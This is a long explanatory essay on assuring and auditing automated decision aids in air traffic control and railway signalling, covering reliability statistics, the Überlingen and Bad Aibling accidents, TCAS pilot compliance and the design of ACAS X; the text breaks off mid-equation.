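# Relying on automated decision aids: assurance before use and audit after use in air traffic control and rail signalling

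## What justifies reliance before use, and what audit shows afterwards

Air traffic controllers, pilots and railway signallers use decision aids, which are systems that detect, predict or recommend something for a person or another system to act on. A flashing label on a radar screen warns a controller that two aircraft are converging. A collision avoidance system tells a pilot to climb or descend. Equipment in the railway track detects a train, and the signal behind the train turns red. The people who depend on these outputs rarely have the time or the means to check them first, so manufacturers, operators and regulators do most of the checking before and after use. Assurance before use is the evidence and preparation they complete before anyone depends on the system, and audit after use is what they learn from its record in service.

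A controller may be watching a dozen aircraft when a short-term conflict alert makes two of their labels flash. SKYbrary's *EUROCONTROL STCA Specification and Guidance Material* (2022) describes this system as helping to prevent collisions by warning in good time that two aircraft have broken the minimum separation or may be about to. The controller has seconds to choose an aircraft, choose a turn or a level, and speak. She could rework the prediction from the heights and speeds on the screen, but that would use up the time the alert was meant to give her, so she needs some other reason to believe it.

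Her own experience gives her little reason to rely on the alert, because losses of separation are so rare. A working paper from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, cites an analysis by CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control organisations. Across 31 of these organisations, CANSO counted 966 losses of separation in 24.4 million instrument flights in 2022, or about one for every 25,000 flights. A single controller will probably see too few in her career to judge the alert by its results, so most of her grounds for relying on it have to come from other people's work.

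### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output without independently checking it. A person can trust a system without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Another may think poorly of her conflict alert but act on it anyway because her workload leaves her no better option. Whether controllers are right to rely on a system depends on what it can do, so asking how much they trust it does not settle the question. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the system's real capability.

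Poor calibration leads to two kinds of failure, for which the standard terms are Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) "misuse" and "disuse". Misuse is overreliance. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and its crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. Disuse is the neglect of a system that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected their automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose one pair of aircraft in 10,000 is heading for a conflict, and the alert catches every such pair but also fires on one harmless pair in 1,000. Roughly ten alerts in every eleven will then be false, although the system misjudges only one pair in 1,000. Nuisance alerts, which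 are correct by the system's own rule but need no action, add to the number a controller learns to dismiss.

### Before use

Certification is a formal finding by an authority that a system meets stated requirements. The supporting argument is often a safety case, a document that sets out, with evidence, why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes it as something its owners maintain throughout a system's life. EUROCONTROL (2009), the European air navigation organisation, has published an outline safety case for conflict alert systems. The international standard IEC 61508, which applies to electronic safety systems more generally, grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.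 At higher levels, the standard recommends more demanding practices for building and checking the software.

A drill is a response that people practise until they can carry it out without deliberation. Someone has already decided, with time to think, what to do when the labels flash. Drills also have to cover failure of the aid. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel of the US National Research Council concluded that continued automation erodes the manual skills of the people it helps, and that recurrent training has to preserve those skills if recovery depends on them. In the panel's analysis, safety depends on how far the time available exceeds the time the operator needs to recover. That margin is hard to measure because researchers time operators in simulators, where participants know that an emergency could come. The panel asked for studies of how to apply those times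 to a real shift.

Graduated authority means extending what a system may do in steps, each conditional on evidence from the one before. The panel based the limit on uncertainty and risk. Where both are low, it accepted a high level of automation in choosing actions. Where they are higher, it wanted the system to do no more than suggest a preferred option, and it wanted the controller to carry out that option herself, by hand or by voice, because doing so would encourage her to review it. The lowest step is shadow mode, in which a system runs in the field with no safety-relevant effect while engineers collect data on its performance. *CUBICS* (2026), a proposal for assessing machine-learning components, treats shadow mode as a way to build up statistical evidence. That evidence is about the machine, however, and shows very little about how people will behave once they rely on it.

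### After use

A log is an automatic record of what a system received, what it put out and, if the designers provided for it, what the operator did next. Logs let an organisation count alerts and compare them with the traffic that triggered them, but they seldom show why a controller did not act on an alert. EUROCONTROL's guidelines for the conflict alert cover the system's whole life, and their first part sets requirements for performance and statistical analyses as well as for controllers' training.

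An occurrence report can explain an event through the account of someone who was involved or saw it. European law requires some of these reports. They include details that no sensor records, such as a confusing display, a distraction, or a warning that everyone on the shift had learned to ignore. But they depend on someone noticing the event and being willing to report it, so a low number of reports can mean either that the operation is safe or that events are going unreported.

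Investigators of a single accident or serious incident use logs, reports, interviews and design documents to work out in detail how it happened. They learn a great deal about one chain of causes but little about how often such chains occur. They may also learn it only after people have died. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) lists the events that had transformed American airspace since the 1950s. Most were accidents, and the panel remarked that the changes might never have taken place without them.

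Audit can quickly refute a claim about a system's reliability, but confirming one takes much longer. The same study describes an outage of a newly installed voice switching system, which American controllers use to talk to pilots and to each other. That one outage lasted as long as the total downtime the specification allowed over hundreds of years.

### How many hours without failure are enough

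If a system's failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is exp(−rT), which is about 5% when rT = 3. An assessor who observes T hours without a failure can therefore state with 95% confidence that r is no higher than about 3/T, because at a higher rate more than 95% of such trials would have produced at least one failure.

To support a fairly modest target of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or one failure in 100,000 hours, an assessor needs 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. A supplier with a fair number of customers can manage that, since about 34 installations running for a year would be enough. One failure during the trial raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours. Using more elaborate methods, Salako and Zhao (2022) also found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that each additional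 failure calls for significantly more operational testing before an assessor can support the claim.

For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the trial grows to 3 billion hours, about 342,000 years for one installation or a decade for 34,000 of them. Civil aviation uses this rate as the limit for catastrophic failure conditions in transport aircraft. The limit is less extreme than it may look, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about one chance in ten of suffering such a failure, and an aircraft carries many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

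In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a slightly stricter case, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure is then 10 billion hours. With one unit on test, the first failure would take more than a million years on average, and with 10,000 units it would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow for testing more than ten units.

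Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. They fitted a curve to the improvement in data from an earlier experiment on six programs and estimated how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be repaired. The estimate was between 150,000 and 680,000 years of testing for five of the programs and about 45,000 years for the sixth. Another way is to run the tests faster than real time. This works for a slow system, such as a program that receives one input a day. If testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the wait drops to about 16 months. Flight controls, however, take ten inputs a second or more, so their tests can hardly be sped up.

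Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe. On their analysis, if she knows only that a program has run for T hours without failing, the probability that it will survive a further t hours is T/(T + t). After a thousand hours without failure, about six weeks, the program therefore has only an even chance of surviving another thousand. To conclude after only a thousand hours of testing that its median life is a million hours, she must essentially have believed that before testing began.

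### What design evidence is supposed to add

Assessors look for grounds for that belief in the design. They examine how the team wrote the software, which reviews and proofs it carried out, how closely the product resembles earlier ones that worked, and whether a second channel can catch an error. They hope this evidence justifies a level of confidence that hours of testing alone never could.

Littlewood and Strigini considered each source of evidence separately. For a good development method, they assumed an observer with no prior opinion who sees the method succeed in n out of n projects. She should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, leaving a 1/12 chance that the new product misses its target. Few methods have even that good a documented record. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the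 program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Separately written versions of a program make a system more reliable, but they tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so an engineer cannot multiply their failure probabilities as if the failures were independent. Combining all the evidence helps, though not dramatically by their estimate.

None of this shows that the software is bad. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that extremely reliable products exist, and cited American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But they argued that nobody could know in advance which products would be that reliable.

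Design evidence is also hard to turn into a number. According to the avionics software standard of the period, its drafters had looked for ways to estimate the probability of remaining errors but found none that deserved enough confidence, so they left out numerical requirements for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that the authorities required a very low failure probability and then certified by a method that could not establish it. British authorities, for example, certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner dependent on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, quotes their head of avionics admitting that they could not fully verify a claim about its software.

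Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the position little better. Engineers who used IEC 61508 still did not agree on what failure rate they could claim from having followed the practices for a given SIL. This is partly because good practice aims to keep faults out altogether, so it is evidence that the program may be perfect but does not support any particular failure rate above zero. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability.

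Some practitioners think it is a mistake to try to put a number on the risk of failure from design faults. They believe probabilities make no sense for such faults, and they fear that demanding a figure tempts people to fool themselves. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a dispute over which practices give better assurance is already a dispute about how often accidents will follow. That seems right, but it does not supply the missing data, and giving a precise figure without evidence is worse than admitting that the figure is unknown.

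The practical solution is to require less reliability from each part of the system. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which an assessor never credits safety-critical software with a probability of failure on demand better than 10⁻⁴, and plant designers add separate safety mechanisms to make up the difference. Air traffic control also has several layers of protection. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, lists procedures, flow restrictions and longer-range conflict detection alongside the short-term alert. If the alert is one of several safeguards, its designers need only a modest reliability claim, of the kind that 34 installations could support in a year. But this works only while the layers fail independently. If a controller stops scanning her screen because she relies on the alert, her scanning no longer provides a separate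 layer of protection.

### What incident counts can show

Audit is limited by the same scarcity of events. For example, suppose a control centre averages four incidents a year of a particular serious kind. Its safety manager wants to detect any increase in risk without launching an inquiry every time the count fluctuates, so she launches one only when a year brings nine or more. If the underlying rate has not changed, chance alone produces a count that high in about 2% of years, which is a tolerable rate of false alarms. But if the underlying rate doubles to eight a year, her rule detects the change in only about 41% of years, and there is roughly a one in five chance that it misses the change for three full years.

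She could lower the trigger to seven. The rule would then catch a doubling in about 69% of years, but it would also raise a false alarm in one ordinary year in nine. After enough pointless inquiries, staff may start to discount her warnings, as controllers do with a conflict alert that goes off too often.

Pooling incident counts helps detect a problem that affects every centre. Ten such centres together average 40 incidents a year, and a trigger of 54 keeps false alarms at about 2% while catching a doubling across all ten almost every time. If the rate doubles at only one centre, the average total rises from 40 to 44, and the pooled count reaches the trigger in about 8% of years. National statistics can therefore look normal when one centre has a problem.

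Both calculations, the 3/T bound and the incident count, assume that failures are independent. Thirty-four installations running identical software share every fault in it, and an input that makes one fail may make them all fail. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider a range of possible starting beliefs and report the least favourable answer, which guards against optimistic assumptions but does not make up for missing evidence.

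The calculations also depend on conditions staying the same. Hours from a quiet sector are weak evidence about a busy one, and a software update can introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of clean hours starts again after each release. Traffic growth also makes incident counts harder for the safety manager to interpret, because it can raise the number of incidents while the risk per flight stays the same.

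The assumption of complete reporting may be the weakest in practice. The working paper with CANSO's 966 losses of separation warns that such low counts can give a false impression of the system's resilience. If the true rate at our control centre doubles from four to eight, but staff go from reporting everything they see to reporting only half of it, the safety manager still counts four.

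## When human and machine disagree: Überlingen 2002 and Bad Aibling 2016

A second layer of protection usually makes a failure of the first less dangerous, but the two layers can also give opposite instructions at once. On the night of 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Tupolev passenger jet to descend while their cockpit collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb. They descended, and so did the Boeing cargo jet they were trying to avoid. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, in 2016, railway signalling equipment prevented a dispatcher from clearing a signal for a train. The dispatcher used an override and sent the train into the path of another.

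The equipment was right in both accidents. After Überlingen, aviation authorities told pilots to follow the equipment when it conflicts with the controller. A railway could not operate under the same rule, because its equipment also blocks safe movements whenever part of it fails.

### How TCAS II works

Large airliners carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which needs no equipment on the ground. Its computer sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer air traffic control radar. The delay before a reply gives the other aircraft's distance, a directional antenna gives its bearing, and the reply contains its altitude. The computer uses successive replies to work out how fast the two aircraft are closing, and once a second it recalculates the time until their closest approach.

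TCAS II bases its warnings on the time left before closest approach because two fast jets close a ten-mile gap much sooner than two slow aircraft do. At Überlingen the aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, so when they were 9.94 nautical miles apart they had about 50 seconds left (9.94 ÷ 710 of an hour). Above 20,000 feet, TCAS II issues its first warning roughly 48 seconds before closest approach and its second at roughly 35 seconds.

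The first warning is a traffic advisory, a synthetic voice calling "traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol on the display. Pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but do not manoeuvre yet. The second is a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. "Climb, climb" means climb at 1,500 feet a minute, and the calculations assume the pilot will begin within five seconds. If the danger persists, the system can increase the required rate to 2,500 feet a minute. When both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The system never advises a turn, and it does not issue resolution advisories close to the ground.

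At Überlingen, the Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev. To keep their paths from crossing, the collision avoidance system issued a descend advisory to the Boeing and a climb advisory to the Tupolev.

### The control room in Zurich

Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the Überlingen collision from cockpit recorders, radar data and the Tupolev's TCAS computer, whose memory survived the crash. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) traces much of what went wrong to Zurich, where Swiss controllers handled that part of German airspace.

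At about 21:15 universal time, one of the two controllers on the night shift left to rest, under an unofficial arrangement that management had tolerated for years. Technicians had just begun work on a new division of the upper airspace. The work put the remaining controller's radar display into a fallback mode without the visual short-term conflict alert, and cut the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A written notice mentioned the fallback mode but did not state that the alert would be missing, and both controllers said afterwards that they had not known about it.

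The controller was now doing several people's jobs. A delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen on a different radio frequency, so he had to roll his chair between two workstations. He tried seven times to phone the airport, but the backup telephone system was faulty. Meanwhile, the Boeing had climbed to 36,000 feet, where the Tupolev was already flying. When the Tupolev's crew first called him, about five minutes before the collision, the two aircraft were still about 64 nautical miles apart. He did not notice that they were approaching each other at right angles and at the same height.

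Controllers at the neighbouring German centre in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict when an alert went off there about two minutes before the collision. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but heard a busy signal at first and later a ringing tone. The rules did not allow them to instruct the aircraft without first coordinating with the responsible controller. Zurich's own audible alert was still working and sounded 32 seconds before the collision. Nobody in the room heard it, although technicians later found no fault in it.

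According to the BFU, the controller had to order the descent by 21:33:49 to preserve the required 1,000 feet of vertical separation. He gave the order one minute later, at 21:34:49.

### The last fifty seconds

Both TCAS computers issued traffic advisories 50 seconds before the collision. The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for well over a minute and had seen that it was at their height. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because his copilot had just gone to the lavatory at the back of the cockpit.

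Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry, because he had crossing traffic. The transmission took nearly eight seconds. Before it ended, the instructor in the right-hand seat, whom the BFU regarded as the pilot in command, told the pilot flying to descend. With 36 seconds left, the controller stopped speaking, the pilot flying pushed the control column forward, and TCAS issued the command "climb, climb".

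A copilot with no duties on that flight, sitting behind them, pointed out the advisory. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. At 30 seconds the pilot pulled back on the column, and the descent stopped steepening. The controller had heard no acknowledgement, so he repeated his instruction one second later, which ended the discussion. At 27 seconds the pilot pushed forward again, and the descent soon exceeded 2,000 feet a minute. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was to their right, at two o'clock, when it was to their left, at ten o'clock, and the instructor searched the wrong part of the sky.

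The Boeing's captain had switched off his autopilot within about two seconds of hearing "descend, descend", and twelve seconds after the advisory he was descending at the required rate. Twenty-two seconds before the collision, TCAS issued an instruction to increase the descent, and he did. His copilot was back in his seat by then, and 13 seconds before the collision the pilots reported a TCAS descent to Zurich. The BFU accepted that they could not have reported earlier, because the frequency was busy. The controller had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved and turned back to the Airbus, and he did not hear the report.

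Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS called for a steeper climb. Only the copilot remarked on it. The aircraft were then descending at almost the same rate, less than 100 feet apart vertically, and they collided at 34,890 feet.

EUROCONTROL specialists simulated the encounter and concluded that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's instruction, though late, could also have prevented the collision. The Boeing had been cruising at about 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev was some 1,100 feet below that height when they collided, so it would have passed underneath if the Boeing had stayed level. Either the advisories or the controller's instruction could have worked alone, but together they led both aircraft to descend to the same height.

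### What the manuals told each crew

The Tupolev's crew could have found support for either choice in their own flight manual. It described TCAS as an additional instrument and ranked keeping a lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision. Its table of responses to "climb, climb" was headed "recommendation to the crew". But a different page prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The equipment manufacturer's guide similarly called the system a backup to air traffic control, but required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance unless they invoked emergency authority.

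International rules did not settle the matter either. ICAO told pilots in its operating procedures that nothing should prevent them from "exercising their best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. Its clearest warning against flying opposite to an advisory was in an attachment to a volume of mainly technical specifications. The BFU found that the procedures did not cover what to do when an advisory and a contrary instruction arrived together. The Joint Aviation Authorities, a body of European regulators, did cover that case in a leaflet, which advised pilots to follow the advisory. But neither operator came from a member state, so the leaflet did not legally bind either crew.

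Under Russia's published right-of-way rules, a pilot who saw an aircraft on his left at the same height was to descend, and the Boeing was on the Tupolev's left. The BFU judged that right-of-way rules had no practical significance that night, because neither crew could judge the other's path by eye. When the resolution advisory came, the Boeing appeared from the Tupolev's cockpit about as large as an object 2.3 millimetres wide seen from a metre away. With no moon and no visible ground, the pilots could see its lights but could not safely estimate its height or direction, so they had little information on which to base the "best judgement" that ICAO wanted to protect.

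The Boeing operator's manual was clearer. Crews had to begin the required manoeuvre immediately and were never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They could disregard an advisory only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were certain they did not need to change course.

Training widened the difference between the two crews. Both of the Boeing's pilots had passed a written test on TCAS and practised responses in a simulator, the captain as recently as the week before the accident. The Tupolev crew's course scheduled 40 hours of theory and eight of practical training, and everyone on the flight deck except the flight engineer had completed it and passed the examination. But their operator had no simulator fitted with TCAS, so they practised in a parked aircraft. Russia did not require the system on domestic flights, and in the first half of 2002 the commander had made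 12 flights abroad with it and the instructor only four. According to the operator, none of its pilots had ever faced a TCAS event. The crew had studied the right response but had not drilled it, and when they received their first real advisory, they were already following an order to do the opposite.

### Why the advisory deserves priority

When a controller and TCAS give conflicting instructions that would each work alone, crews need a rule about which to obey. Either rule would have been better than leaving the choice to each crew, but the BFU had good reasons to prefer the TCAS advisory. TCAS recalculated the danger every second, while the Zurich controller's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. The last two radar updates came 20 and eight seconds before the collision. At 20 seconds, the Boeing had lost so little height that the change was still within the display's tolerance. Its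 descent became visible only at eight seconds, which was too late to matter.

The controller also spoke to only one crew, while TCAS gave both crews complementary instructions. Nothing transmitted these advisories to the ground, so he could learn of them only if the pilots told him while they were busy flying the manoeuvre. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only after normal separation has failed or seems about to fail, so by the time an advisory conflicts with a controller's instruction, the controller's plan has probably already gone wrong.

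TCAS still has limits. An aircraft carries a single unit with no backup, and operators may fly for up to ten days with it out of order. It cannot detect aircraft without working transponders. The BFU nevertheless argued that a pilot has no better basis for a decision in the seconds available, and that TCAS "only makes sense if worldwide all crews rely on the system". If one crew flies against its advisory, the other can be worse off obeying its own than ignoring it, as happened to the Boeing's pilots.

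### The earlier warning from Japan

Two Japan Airlines crews had already been through almost the same sequence on 31 January 2001, when a controller's error put a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 on converging paths near the city of Yaizu. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (June 2001) gives the investigators' account. The 747 was climbing when the controller ordered it to descend. TCAS then issued its pilot a climb advisory, but he kept descending. The DC-10's crew received a descend advisory and followed it, so both aircraft descended.

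Fullbrook (2002) wrote that the two aircraft passed 10 metres apart, while other accounts of the official findings put the vertical distance at 20 to 60 metres. The 747's crew avoided a collision with a violent last-moment manoeuvre that injured 100 people on board, according to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*. The 747 alone was carrying 427 people. FlightGlobal (2001) reported that the two crews could see each other. The 747's crew had decided to ignore the advisory.

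The essential facts were therefore in the newspapers a year before Überlingen. The rules did not change because the international process waited for the final Japanese report, which investigators completed on 12 July 2002, more than 17 months after the near-collision and 11 days after the Überlingen collision. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (ICAO, 2003), ICAO's Air Navigation Commission reviewed the rules after that report came out. Japanese investigators asked for advisories to take precedence over controllers' orders.

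On 30 August 2002, seven weeks after the report, ICAO wrote to its member states asking them to act urgently to make sure that national and airline documents stressed the importance of following an advisory, and of never manoeuvring against one, even if a controller gave conflicting instructions. Überlingen had made the matter pressing by then, so nobody can know how fast ICAO would have acted on the Japanese case alone. But such a letter did not need a 17-month investigation, because the June 2001 account contained enough to justify a warning to pilots, if not yet a permanent rule.

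The BFU lists this letter among the guidance available before the accident and dates it to 1997. ICAO's date fits the letter's reference number better. If ICAO's date is right, the clearest international wording on training reached airlines only after the collision.

### The new rule and the reversal logic

In March 2003, ICAO's Council adopted a new standard, effective that November, requiring airlines to include instructions and training requirements for collision avoidance systems in their operations manuals. Revised operating procedures strengthened the instruction to follow an advisory and not to fly against it. Controllers were already required to stop trying to alter an aircraft's path once its pilot reported an advisory. That rule could not have helped in Zurich, where the controller missed the report, and ICAO proposed to study whether aircraft could transmit advisories to the ground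 automatically.

Engineers also had a way to make TCAS II cope better with a crew that flew the wrong way. Version 7, which both aircraft carried, could already reverse an advisory, for example by telling a descending crew to climb. It did so only under strict conditions, so that frequent changes would not make crews lose confidence in the system. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory, and at least four had to remain before the predicted collision. The predicted miss distance had to be larger in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 feet. The aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction already.

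The Tupolev and the Boeing never met that last condition because they were descending almost side by side, so the advisory was not reversed. Before the accident, engineers had developed a modification, CP 112, for such cases. In EUROCONTROL's simulation using the Überlingen data, the modified logic reversed the advisory. The aircraft would have passed with enough vertical distance if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the new instruction.

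Version 7.1, which European rules have required on existing aircraft since December 2015, includes a later form of that modification. The modification detects when two aircraft stay close in height while both climb or both descend, as happened at Überlingen. Version 7.1 also replaced the ambiguous advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The reversal still works only if at least one crew follows it, and that crew must do the opposite of an instruction they have just begun to follow.

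### How often pilots follow advisories

Seventeen years after Überlingen, pilots had long been required to follow advisories, but the best measurements showed that they often did not. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, reported on a EUROCONTROL study covering nine million flight hours. The sample came from 365 days of traffic in core European airspace (Drozdowski 2020, *TCAS pilot compliance assessment*). The analysts counted only advisories that the aircraft's transponder had confirmed by data link, then used radar recordings to judge whether the pilots had followed them.

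They classified 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases the crew flew the opposite way or did not follow the advisory. IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international pilots' and controllers' federations, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%. Many crews were merely slow to respond. Compliance had improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, though crews were still not flying almost a third of advisories correctly.

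Pilots complied no better with plain instructions to climb or descend. According to FlightGlobal, compliance never exceeded 30%, however long the instructions lasted. About half of the pilots failed to reach the required vertical rate, even though the analysts allowed a generous margin, and up to 22% of reactions were in the opposite direction. If two crews each had an independent 38% chance of responding correctly, both would do so in about one coordinated encounter in seven.

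These numbers do not translate directly into collision risk. Advisories are issued with time to spare, many need only a small change of path, and it may be enough for one crew to comply. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its study was not well suited to determining whether wrong responses had reduced safety. Radar data is also coarser than data from an aircraft's own recorder. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that airborne data could overcome some of the limitations, but that logistic, commercial and legal obstacles generally prevent analysts from getting it. The results also depend heavily on how compliance is defined. An estimate based on pilots' own accounts put the share of advisories not followed at only around 11%. A pilot who climbed late and too gently may sincerely report having followed the advisory, while the radar analysis counts the same response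 as a failure.

Even so, the gap between what designers assumed and what crews do is hard to dismiss. The collision-avoidance logic calculates an escape manoeuvre on the assumption that the pilot will respond within five seconds and reach a stated rate of climb or descent. Tests of the computer can confirm that it issues the right advisory at the right time without revealing that pilots do not usually respond this way. Showing that took a year of operational records, which had been available in principle since radar stations began storing the data.

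Training partly explains why some pilots don't follow advisories. According to the *TCAS RA Survey*, crews practised the more demanding advisories, which require one aircraft to cross the other's height, only about 30% of the time. About 5% of the pilots who had failed to follow an advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. In addition, an average of 122 flights a day crossed core European airspace with TCAS out of service.

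Manufacturers have tried to reduce the pilot's share of the task. Airbus offers one function that reduces advisories in crowded airspace and another that helps crews fly them through the autopilot and flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer. Engineers have also designed ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II. If an autopilot flies the advisory, hesitation and the habit of obeying the last human voice on the radio matter less, but the crew relies more heavily on the advisory being right.

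### Bad Aibling: when the override was the danger

Railway signalling gives the machine priority by design. The interlocking, the equipment that links signals, points and train detection, prevents a dispatcher from clearing a signal into an occupied section or setting conflicting routes. If the dispatcher tries, the signal stays red. On a single-track line, the interlocking prevents the dispatcher from sending trains towards each other.

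At 06:47 on 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on on the single track between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, killing twelve people. The German rail accident investigation office (Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung) published its findings in September 2018 as *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling*. The interlocking had prevented the dispatcher from setting a route that conflicted with the one already set for the opposing train. He bypassed it with a substitute signal, a group of white lights that authorises a driver to pass a main signal at red. When he realised his mistake, he made an emergency radio call, but it did not reach the drivers.

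The override exists because an interlocking cannot always distinguish an occupied section from an equipment fault. Axle counters detect trains on this line by counting wheels into a section and out again. If one of them miscounts, an empty section appears occupied, and the interlocking keeps the signal red. This is the right way to fail, but dispatchers still need a way to move the train, or a faulty sensor could strand passengers for hours and halt the whole line. They can dictate a written order to the driver, which is slow and leaves room for misunderstanding. A substitute signal also authorises the driver to pass the red signal, but requires less talking, and every main signal between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor has one.

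Normally the dispatcher relies on the interlocking to establish that the line is clear, but when he uses the substitute signal he has to establish this himself. If he has misread the timetable or lost track of a train, he has bypassed the equipment that would have caught his error. The driver, who is relying on him, sees a valid signal and has no reason to doubt it. Neither cab at Bad Aibling had equipment to detect the other train directly, as TCAS detects other aircraft.

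A rule that people must always follow the machine would have prevented both accidents. For pilots, such a rule does little harm, because an unnecessary advisory usually means a brief climb or descent before the crew returns to its cleared height. A controller who disagrees with the advisory is probably working from older information. A dispatcher who disagrees with an interlocking, however, may well be right. Suppose that 95 of every 100 refusals that puzzle him come from failed sensors and five from real conflicts. A ban on overrides would stop 95 trains unnecessarily, but letting him follow his own judgement would be safe only if he recognised the other five. He would also learn from experience that a refusal usually means a fault, much as a controller who gets frequent nuisance alerts learns to dismiss the next one.

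A useful restriction therefore has to separate those two kinds of refusal. An interlocking can often distinguish a section that merely appears occupied from one over which it has already locked a route for an opposing train. Engineers can then block the substitute signal only in the second case. Such a block would have stopped the dispatcher at Bad Aibling from using the signal. The block cannot be absolute, because a fault can leave a route locked after the train has gone. Staff then need a slower way to release the route, preferably one that requires a second person to confirm where each train is.

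German interlockings count each use of the substitute signal, and the dispatcher has to record a reason, so supervisors can find out whether an emergency measure has become routine. German rules also provide a stricter signal, under which the driver must go slowly enough to stop within the distance he can see. This protects well against hitting a stationary train but may not be enough against an oncoming one, because the other driver has an ordinary green signal and no instruction to slow down.

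## Certifying computed advice: the collision avoidance system ACAS X

Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when they can see no reason for it, so safety depends heavily on how the computer chooses it. TCAS II uses rules that engineers wrote and revised over several decades. To choose between a climb and a descent, for example, it models a standard version of each and picks the one that gives more separation. Many other rules, such as the reversal logic in version 7.1, compensate for noisy measurements and for variation in how pilots respond. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes the TCAS logic as difficult to modify.

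In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began funding a successor called ACAS X. Its engineers describe how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome would be, rather than writing rules for when to alert. From this description, a computer works out the best advice for every situation in advance, and the aircraft carries the results as a table of numbers. This method removes many hand-written rules that could contain mistakes, but the advice is only as good as the engineers' description.

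### Calculating the advice

The engineers set the problem up as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a series of decisions under uncertainty. Each state in the process describes the situation at one moment. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists five quantities that identify a state in the ACAS X tables: the estimated time to closest approach, the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, and any advisory already in force. In each state, the possible actions are to issue one of several advisories or to issue none. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after each action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

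Finally, the engineers assign a very large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to an advisory, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb. The best action has the lowest expected total penalty, including penalties for anything that may follow from it.

A computer finds it by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. Write J₀(s) for the cost of being in state s at that moment: large if the aircraft nearly collide and zero if they don't. For k seconds earlier, the lowest expected cost is

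Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

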